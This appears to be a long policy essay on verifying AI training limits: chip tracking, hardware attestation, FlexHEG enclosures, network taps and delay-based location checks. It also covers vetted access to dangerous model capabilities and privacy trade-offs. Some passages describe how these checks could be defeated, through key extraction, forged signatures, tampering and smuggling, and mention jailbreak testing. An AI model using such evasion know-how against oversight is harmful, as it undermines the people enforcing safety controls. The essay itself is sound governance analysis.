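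Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of looking for suspicious buildings. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so there are few places to start counting. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could do this now, although they would still have to trace chips that buyers already own or that smugglers have moved.

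### How intrusive the search has to be

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement by itself, but they differ greatly in what they expose.

| Layer | What the verifier collects | Main intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Exposes contents if the chip is insecure |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Exposes contents unless a secure device analyses them |
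| Sensors, such as power meters | Measurements to compare with declared jobs | Slight for the sensors, more for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Limited if the programme covers only violations |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Pressure on individuals, especially with lie detectors |
| Intelligence activities | Whatever agencies can obtain | No agreed limit |

The scheme is much narrower than pervasive monitoring because it covers only organisations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues think that governments might set the threshold at hundreds of thousands. They chose to count compute partly because the alternatives are more intrusive. Monitoring electricity use would affect everyone, and algorithms take up so little space that finding one would mean searching people's files. A list of who owns large numbers of chips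 is also less sensitive than a record of how the chips were used.

Most of the search for hidden training runs needs only that list. Reading the contents of declared jobs does not reveal an undeclared data centre, so the possibility of secret runs is a reason to track chips rather than read everyone's code. Under either version of the least-restrictive-means rule, a government could not use that possibility to justify pervasive monitoring of companies that have already accounted for their chips.

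Rules on how companies use their models would be more intrusive than a limit on training. Under such rules, Baker and colleagues would have companies declare usage data, including what people typed, although secure machines would check it. The two governments in the opening example can avoid this because a verifier checking a limit of 10²⁶ training operations has no reason to look at anyone's conversations.

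Intelligence agencies are the most troubling layer. Harack and colleagues want them to double-check that declarations are complete, and they may be the only way to find a data centre built with smuggled chips. But an agency that breaks into a rival's laboratory to look for hidden runs can also steal the weights that the cryptography was meant to protect. Rivals will spy on each other with or without an agreement, so the agreement should be judged by how much spying it would add. It might reduce spying if each side could learn what it needs from chip counts and proofs.

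The search will also tend to widen. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. If the number halved every year, a limit that covers a cluster of 10,000 chips today would have to cover one of about 300 in five years, and many university laboratories would then fall under it. Harack and colleagues already assume that verifiers will have to cover small data centres, and they note that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can hold back a given capability in this way forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences before the capability spreads. A government that failed to use that time would eventually have to give up the limit or search ordinary people's computers.

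## Chips that vouch for what they run and where they are

A list of who owns which chips does not show what the chips are doing or whether they have moved since inspectors counted them. Engineers have proposed that chips report both through attestation, in which a hardware component signs a statement about its own state. Cloud providers already offer attestation to customers who want evidence that other users of the same machines cannot read their data.

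Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the version in the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. In outline, attestation has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the company fuses a secret key onto the chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The system then measures the loaded software by hashing it, as a developer does when it commits to a file.
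3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement. The number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the measurement in a list of approved software.

A valid report proves that something holding a genuine chip's key signed that measurement. If the approved software counts operations and stops at a limit, the verifier can conclude that the chip is bound by that limit without seeing anyone's code or data.

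That conclusion also depends on things the report cannot prove: that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key and built in no hidden way around the checks, that nobody else has extracted the key, and that the approved software does what the verifier thinks it does. Intel's processors have had similar protected areas for years, and Ansari lists a series of attacks that broke into them.

Scale is another problem. Ansari writes that Nvidia's system did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, as all frontier training runs do, though Nvidia had said a later generation would.

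An American regulator may be willing to trust Nvidia when checking an American developer, but a Chinese inspector checking the same developer would have to trust a company that answers to the American government. Two of the designs below try to solve this problem, and a third avoids most of it by checking only where a chip is.

### FlexHEG

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, general-purpose processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the second processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

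The design and software would be open source, so every government could look for hidden functions. Governments would still have to confirm that factories followed the published design. Petrie and colleagues think random inspections and other supply-chain checks could do this.

The second processor could stop a training run at an agreed number of operations or verify that a developer had not used certain data. It could also require a standard set of tests during training, or encrypt the finished weights so that they work only on other FlexHEG chips. Because the processor would enforce these rules inside the enclosure, developers would have to report very little. Petrie and colleagues rule out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review, and expect the chips to work even in a building with no outside connection.

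FlexHEG would therefore protect privacy well but considerably restrict developers' freedom of action. A developer under a reporting duty can still exceed a limit and defend its decision in court, whereas FlexHEG chips would make exceeding the limit impossible, even if the limit were badly written or an emergency justified breaking it. Petrie and colleagues see prevention as an advantage because some violations might do damage that nobody could repair or punish afterwards. That is a good reason to build a few limits against catastrophe into hardware, but a poor reason to build in ordinary regulation.

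In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but did not know how much security it could provide without making chips much worse value for money. They expected development to take several years. A demonstration unit was being developed for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI chip, but it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much an AI chip would slow down if a second processor handled all its traffic.

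### Checking the cables instead of the chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It assumes that each government trusts only processors made and assembled in its own country, so it does not try to find a chip that two rivals can both trust.

To collect evidence, the system would use passive optical splitters in the cables to copy the light signals entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic and sends the verifier only the signed hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching traffic into isolated computers on its own site, where each side repeats the work on its own machines. If their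 results agree, a short answer in a format fixed in advance leaves the site.

The developer also gets a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends out, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they contain no stolen secrets. This is the main improvement on a jointly built data centre, where both sides would have to trust the same machines. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers.

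Since nothing inside the AI chips has to change, governments could add the system to existing data centres. Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system to see whether it meets these targets. Checking training could be particularly expensive, because chips exchange far more data with each other during training than a chatbot exchanges with its users.

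Unmonitored hardware is a more basic problem. One critic of the draft objected that it does nothing about secret data centres, so the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips. The author agreed that this was very important but left it out because it was more a political problem than a technical one.

The draft is also more intrusive than the short answers suggest. Cankaya's principle is to "capture everything" and audit random samples later. The records would include a model's inputs and outputs, which for a chatbot means people's conversations. The developer would have to keep them for as long as a verifier might ask about them, and Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old records with better software. A company that deletes conversations after a month might have to stop, and the stored copies would be available to hackers and courts as well as to the treaty's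 auditors.

Cankaya wants such detailed records because totals reveal little about whether a country is obeying a ban on, say, using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns. Random checks could expose a large campaign, but they would miss rare misuse. Suppose a company answers 10 billion requests a day and auditors find nothing wrong with a random 10,000. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the requests break the rules, but there could still be up to about 3 million violations a day. Under the trade-off version of the least-restrictive-means rule, the chance of catching a lone attacker would therefore add almost nothing to the case for keeping everyone's conversations.

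### How a chip can prove where it is

A government that wants to stop chip smuggling needs to know roughly where a chip is, not what it is running. It can find the rough location by timing a signal.

A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes t seconds,

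distance ≤ 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres. A careful verifier would still use the larger figure, in case a smuggler has a faster radio link.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply does not prove that it is in China, because the network may be busy. The landmark also has to be close to the chip for the result to be useful, because the area within 1,500 kilometres of Hanoi includes much of southern China.

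Using several landmarks narrows the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually precise enough to identify the country but not the building. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

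Physical trackers are easier to fool than delay checks, where the answer has to come from a key inside the chip. A satellite-positioning (GPS) receiver relies on radio signals that a smuggler can imitate, and a radio tag shows only its own location, so a smuggler can leave it in the warehouse when moving the chip. But a battery-powered tracker can keep reporting while the chip is switched off in a shipping crate.

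### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

The US Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, through either location checks or inventory monitoring. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed for this step. The act was not yet law, and congressional leaders had not yet released the full defence package.

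Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply with the act as drafted: facility inspections, company declarations, or signals from the chips. The least-restrictive-means rule gives some support to the signals. They reveal a chip's rough location but nothing about the work it is doing, so they intrude less than an inspection, and they would be harder for a smuggler to fake than a declaration. Declarations intrude least, but they depend on the honesty of the people the law is meant to catch.

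Nvidia's position is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this.

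On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

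The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence about smugglers, who would not willingly install the software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

| | FlexHEG | Cankaya's draft | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
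| What the verifier learns | That the chip enforces agreed rules | Whether sampled work matches the developer's account and the rules | Roughly where the chip is |
| New AI chips needed | Yes | No | Not for recent models |
| What the verifier has to trust | The factories and the enclosure | Its own equipment, and physical security on the site | The manufacturer and the chip's key |
| Main intrusion | The owner loses some control of the chip | The developer must store its users' data | Someone keeps a record of where chips are |

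### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms, including location checks, into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has a rating on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones are mostly familiar, such as cloud billing records, electricity meters, inspections and export controls. Software-based location checks are rated one step lower. On-chip counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches still need research. Cryptographic locks that would let several governments jointly approve a training run are speculative.

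Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Where sources disagreed, the ratings reflect the more cautious one. They are based on published work, so they would miss any progress that companies or governments have kept secret, though a rival government could hardly rely on that progress either.

One estimate in the taxonomy is that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then need four more years to spread widely enough. A programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. China is trying to build its own advanced chip industry, which would make it harder for a few manufacturing countries to set the rules. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. It may therefore be too late to make everyone use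 the chips by the time they are ready.

Domestic regulators have less need to wait, because the H100 already counts its operations and they could ask developers to report the count. Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and people can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. The taxonomy suggests using them where companies cooperate and keeping sealed processors for international agreements. This fits the least-restrictive-means rule, because a company with little reason to cheat should not have to accept hardware designed to resist a hostile state.

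### Physical attacks

Nvidia designed the H100's defences to protect cloud customers from each other, not to stop an owner from attacking the chip in a laboratory. Such an owner can try to infer the chip's secrets from its power use, disturb it so that it skips a check, or open it up.

Ansari thinks the danger depends on the attacker. Companies trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for software flaws, which established techniques can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups could attack the hardware of selected chips. A government could take a chip apart completely, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key does little to hide a large training run. A government would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, so that every chip has the same hidden weakness.

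FlexHEG relies on its enclosure to destroy the chip's secrets before an intruder reaches them. Ansari quotes its designers' admission that early versions "may need to compromise on security", but argues that protection need not be perfect, as long as attacks cost companies and criminals more than compliance would and attacks by governments leave traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works on a similar principle.

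Cankaya is more pessimistic and doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", make hardware that its owner cannot secretly tamper with. The draft therefore includes cameras, sensors or guards at the data centre, and a record of who enters and which devices they touch. Both answers bring back some of the inspection that attestation was supposed to replace. Inspectors learn much less from examining seals and cables than from reading code, but the data centre's staff would work under constant observation.

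### From reporting to switching off

A chip that can prove which software it is running can also block unapproved software. The H100 already checks for a signature when it starts. Adding a licence that expires would turn the same kind of check into an off-switch. One proposal in the taxonomy would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired, and another would disable a chip that could not prove its location.

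Whoever issued the licences could use them as a weapon in a trade dispute. Governments that import chips would have good reason to refuse, and Ansari considers this objection political, so better engineering would not remove it. Beijing objected even to the present American proposals in July, when Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two export-control bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

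FlexHEG faces the same objection, because its designers suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Petrie and colleagues propose two safeguards. An update would need signatures from at least k of n authorised parties, and owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might only limit how many chips can work together.

With five governments and a quorum of three, any three can impose new rules on the other two. Raising the quorum to four protects the minority better, but it lets any two governments block an update that everyone else needs. The basic rules keep chips running during such a dispute, which protects a hospital or a university with a small cluster. A frontier developer would benefit much less, because a limit on cluster size would break up the large clusters it uses for training.

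A location check doesn't need an off-switch. The chip can respond to the landmark server, and officials can investigate if the responses stop. If that works about as well against smuggling as disabling the chip would, the least-restrictive-means rule favours it. A legislature could also forbid any remote shutdown function, which would partly address the worry that a mild measure will lead to a harsher one. However, the manufacturer would still sign the firmware, so foreign buyers would have to trust it not to add the function later.

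### If the cryptography fails

All these designs depend on signatures that nobody can forge. An attacker who tampers with hardware has to break chips one at a time, but a flaw in the mathematics of a signature method could let someone forge reports for every chip that uses it. A smuggler could then place an ordinary computer beside the landmark server in Singapore and have it sign replies as if it were chips that are actually in China.

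This worry became more than theoretical in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their tests of unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

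*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement named no algorithms and that the companies will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any chip's attestation is affected. The recommended replacements include new signature methods, so assuming the older ones are safe would be unwise.

A website can change its cryptography with a software update, but a chip may have its cryptographic method built into the circuits. Ansari warned in April that if such a method becomes obsolete, someone has to replace the hardware. One off-switch design in the taxonomy would spread thousands of tiny locks across each chip, with the ECDSA signature method and the public keys hardwired into them. ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, and chips built this way could never switch to one.

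FlexHEG's second processor is programmable, so an update could give it a new signature method. But the part that checks the update's signature would already have to be secure, or an attacker could install a forged update first. Cankaya's system has the advantage that its taps and computers are separate from the AI chips, so governments could replace them without replacing a data centre's most expensive hardware.

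The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which helped decide what to disclose and when. That secrecy gives defenders time, but it complicates any treaty that relies on older signatures. Until the details are public, a Chinese verifier could not rule out that American agencies know how to forge the reports it receives.

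## Controlling access to dangerous capabilities

Attested chips and cryptographic proofs help officials check what developers do, but they don't stop a customer from misusing a finished model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can decide what each customer may do with it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes this as an emerging way to deploy AI safely. Structured access lets people use an AI system at arm's length, under controls meant to prevent harmful uses and to stop users from removing the restrictions by modifying or copying the system.

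A developer can give people the benefit of a model by letting them use it through a website, without giving them the model file. Anyone who has the file can retrain it or pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Shevlane compares controlled access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

Withholding part of the file does not work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use the model however they liked. Shevlane concludes that no amount of shared information allows only beneficial uses.

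A developer can build limits into the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests, or into the procedure for using it. A company that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical texts out of the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. It also has to keep the weights secret and may have to cap the number of questions, because a customer with enough answers could train a copy of the model on them.

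Under pervasive monitoring, everyone can use the capability but is monitored for abuse. Under structured access, most people get a limited model, and the company checks only those who want more. If software under structured access mistakenly blocked requests from the million harmless users whom the scanner flagged for staff in the earlier example, those users would lose an answer, but nobody would need to read what they wrote.

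### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only Fable has the safeguards on hacking and biology. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is limited to approved organisations and individuals in cybersecurity and biomedical research, who apply through separate programmes.

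Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because attackers can use the same skills as defenders to find flaws. Such blocks can be far too broad. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work on virology and toxicology.

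Security professionals who need more can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
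| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of legitimate security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and the work that the middle tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader and supply evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The company must also attest that it runs background checks.

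Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention, unless their organisation has an exemption. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets the period at 30 days for prompts and outputs. A small group of reviewers can read a conversation only if software flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks them to. They cannot copy or export it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they view it. Anthropic keeps data longer only for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty.

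An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but does not specify the period.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style "know-your-customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, which existing members had to set up by 1 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Members may work only on systems they own, operate or have permission to test. Organisations apply separately and supply a list of approved users. OpenAI's *TAC Addendum* limits a government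 tier to defensive work.

OpenAI does not seem to have published how long it keeps applicants' work on file under this programme. Applicants need to know this to judge how intrusive the programme is.

### How outsiders can test a model without its weights

Structured access can also serve auditors. A regulator who doubts a company's summary of its own risk tests needs someone independent to repeat them, and that person doesn't need the weights. The simplest method is to question the model through the company's servers and study the answers. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge would want the safeguards switched off, since a refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer.

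Some tests require access to the model's internals, for instance to see which parts become active when it answers. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could write a program for this and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

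Government testers already have some access of this kind. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute several early versions of its defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The testers found a range of weaknesses, some of them before Anthropic released the models.

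Letting auditors test a model is one of the easier measures to justify under the least-restrictive-means rule. Auditors write their own questions, so they learn about the model without seeing any customer's conversations. The burden falls on the developer, which has to provide staff and computers and accept some risk of a leak.

An auditor who works through the developer's servers must trust the developer to connect the right model. A dishonest developer could run the tests on a less dangerous version. This would be harder if it had to publish a commitment to the weights before the test and later show that its customers were using the same weights. Access is also less useful if the developer can withdraw it after a bad result, and Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access.

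### Removing the capability instead

Vetting applicants still requires someone to check identities and, usually, to keep records. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a measure that requires neither: it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

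The filter therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise, or about a sixth. The most likely explanation for the rest of the rise is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The model did not obviously lose much of that skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of ordinary programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

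An attacker would notice the difference mainly on hard targets. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found even Kimi K3 capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it a target and access to the network. A model that does far better than K3 on Moonshot's test is unlikely to be safer.

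The result is weaker evidence about filtering in general. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Moonshot could not undo what K3 had already learned. Filtering the data from the beginning might achieve more. Filtering may also work better for subjects such as virology, where a model needs specialised facts it is less likely to pick up from general practice.

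Under the equal-effect version of the rule, a filter this weak does not count as an alternative to vetting users. It is still worth having because it exposes nobody's data and seems to cost little. But it also harms defenders who use the model, because they lose the same capabilities as attackers and cannot apply to get them back.

### Identity checks and anonymity

People who want the stronger model have to give up their anonymity, and some have good reasons to keep it. A researcher who studies spyware that her own government uses might not want a company to hold her passport alongside a record of her work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the selfie check creates a template of the user's face. The chat service Discord chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026, then dropped the plan after users protested.

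The burden of identification does not fall only on people who want dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic may also ask for identification during routine checks on its platform. This weakens the usual reply that nobody has to apply, although the researcher can still have the general model review code or help her fix known flaws without applying.

A milder check is possible in principle. A professional body could verify the researcher and give her a digital credential, and a zero-knowledge proof could show the AI company that she holds a valid one without revealing her name. The credential could produce the same code each time she applied, so she could not return under a new identity after a ban. If this worked as well as a passport check, even the equal-effect version of the rule would require it. The credential would protect her privacy less if the company kept her prompts, because her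 work might reveal who she is.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed its grounds for refusal, including the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds are sensible, but they leave a lot to judgement.

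Anthropic also has commercial interests, since it sells a security product and must approve each service that security firms build on the programme. The US government has influence too, because it takes part in every review for the highest tier, and this would include the review of a European grid operator that wanted access. In June 2026 Anthropic restored some organisations' access to Mythos only after the US government gave permission, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

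Companies that control access to dangerous capabilities sometimes make serious mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a company requires its customers to show passports, it is fair to ask the company to let outsiders check its safeguards.

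Shevlane answers the worry about centralised power in two ways. First, publishing a model lets each user do what they like with it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. A community that wants to forbid some use of AI can do so more easily if access is controlled. Second, publishing may not help people with little power. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, and an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss.

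These replies show that open release would not necessarily distribute power more fairly, but not that an AI company should control access. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments could set the standards, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who gets which capabilities. Such a body would have no product to sell, and a rejected applicant could at least expect it to treat similar cases alike.

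### Why companies still monitor

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule began in June 2026 and covered Fable as well as Mythos. It therefore applied to organisations that never asked for the dangerous capabilities, some of which previously had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. Consumers' conversations were already subject to retention. In practice, structured access has supplemented monitoring instead of replacing it.

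Anthropic's reason for keeping what people wrote is that some attacks can be seen only across many requests. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A company could notice this without keeping the text by counting the blocked requests on each account, and it could suspend any account with too many. Counting blocks would not catch an attacker who used hundreds of accounts, or a spy who split an operation into requests that each looked innocent.

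Vetting doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that some misuse comes from people who have stolen a customer's login. Qualified people can also be dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). An identity check might well have confirmed that they were scientists.

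Monitoring a vetted group is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone. If a programme had 100,000 harmless members and its scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would read the work of about 100 innocent people instead of a million. Members would also know the terms before they joined.

Companies are also looking for ways to monitor without holding the data. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models without data retention. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tolerate some extra risk from these customers for a while, which is the kind of judgement the trade-off version of the rule requires.

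*OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a different approach, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026. Its Private Safety Processing checks for risky activity without retaining prompts or replies, and staff cannot read them. It may miss attacks spread over many requests unless it keeps some other trace of them. If either system detects misuse as well as ordinary retention does, the company would have no good reason to keep prompts and replies itself.

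### Models that anyone can download

A company can't control access to a model whose weights are public, because it can't vet the people who run the model on their own machines or see what they ask. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attempts to develop exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even if the safeguards had blocked them, a user with the weights could retrain the model to remove those safeguards.

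Supporters of structured access reply that restricting access provides time. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. That time may be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, with safeguards, less than three months after the limited release. Moonshot's score rose from 33% to 81% in a single upgrade.

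Open weights do not strengthen the case for reading everyone's chatbot conversations, because doing so would not reveal someone running a downloaded model. To reach that person, governments would have to monitor people's own computers or stop developers from publishing the most dangerous weights. A ban on publication would expose far less private information, but it would also take those models away from everyone who uses them harmlessly, including people who chose them so that no company would see their work.

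For biological weapons, laboratories that make DNA to order can also screen customers' requests, whichever AI model the customers used. This affects only people who are trying to buy something dangerous. Hackers don't need such a supplier, so restricting a hacking model helps only if defenders use the time gained to repair their software.

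## The argument that existential stakes cancel the rule

When a company vets its customers or a government counts AI chips, some risk remains that a harsher measure might remove. If that risk is human extinction, refusing the harsher measure to protect privacy can seem irresponsible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) argues that constant surveillance of everyone on Earth may be necessary if a technology ever lets almost anyone cause mass destruction, though he does not judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall.

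The general argument has four premises:

1. The loss at stake is vastly larger than any intrusion.
2. The harsher measure lowers the risk at least slightly more than the milder one.
3. Governments may weigh rights against expected losses.
4. The harsher measure adds no comparable risk of its own.

If all four premises are true, governments must always choose the harshest measure that works. Few people would defend that conclusion, but anyone who dismisses a milder measure just by pointing to the risk of extinction relies on something like these premises.

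The earlier invented example shows why the argument is tempting. The yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.40% with metadata reports and 0.38% with reading everything. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that difference of 0.02 percentage points amounts to 0.0002 × 8 billion, or 1.6 million expected deaths a year. This is more than the World Health Organization's estimate of roughly 1.2 million road deaths a year worldwide. The 1.6 million is an average, and in almost every year the catastrophe would not happen under either scheme.

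### Intrusion that gains nothing

Even enormous stakes cannot justify a harsher measure that reduces risk no more than a milder one. The harsher measure's added benefit is Δp × L, where Δp is the extra reduction in the probability of the loss and L is the size of the loss. If both measures work equally well, Δp is zero, so the added benefit is zero however large L is.

The equal-effect version of the least-restrictive-means rule therefore still applies even if all four premises are true. If chip-hour records show that a customer stayed below a legal limit, high stakes give officials a good reason to make sure the records are reliable, but no reason to read the customer's code.

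This protects people only from pointless intrusion, and in the example the equal-effect version already allows officials to read everything. The argument challenges the trade-off version, under which a gain of 0.02 points may be too small to justify reading everything.

### How much the size of the loss settles

Everyone's death would be worse than the loss of everyone's privacy, but the harsher measure is certain to intrude on privacy and has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of making a difference to survival. It is therefore worth adopting only if everyone's death would be more than 5,000 times as bad as the intrusion.

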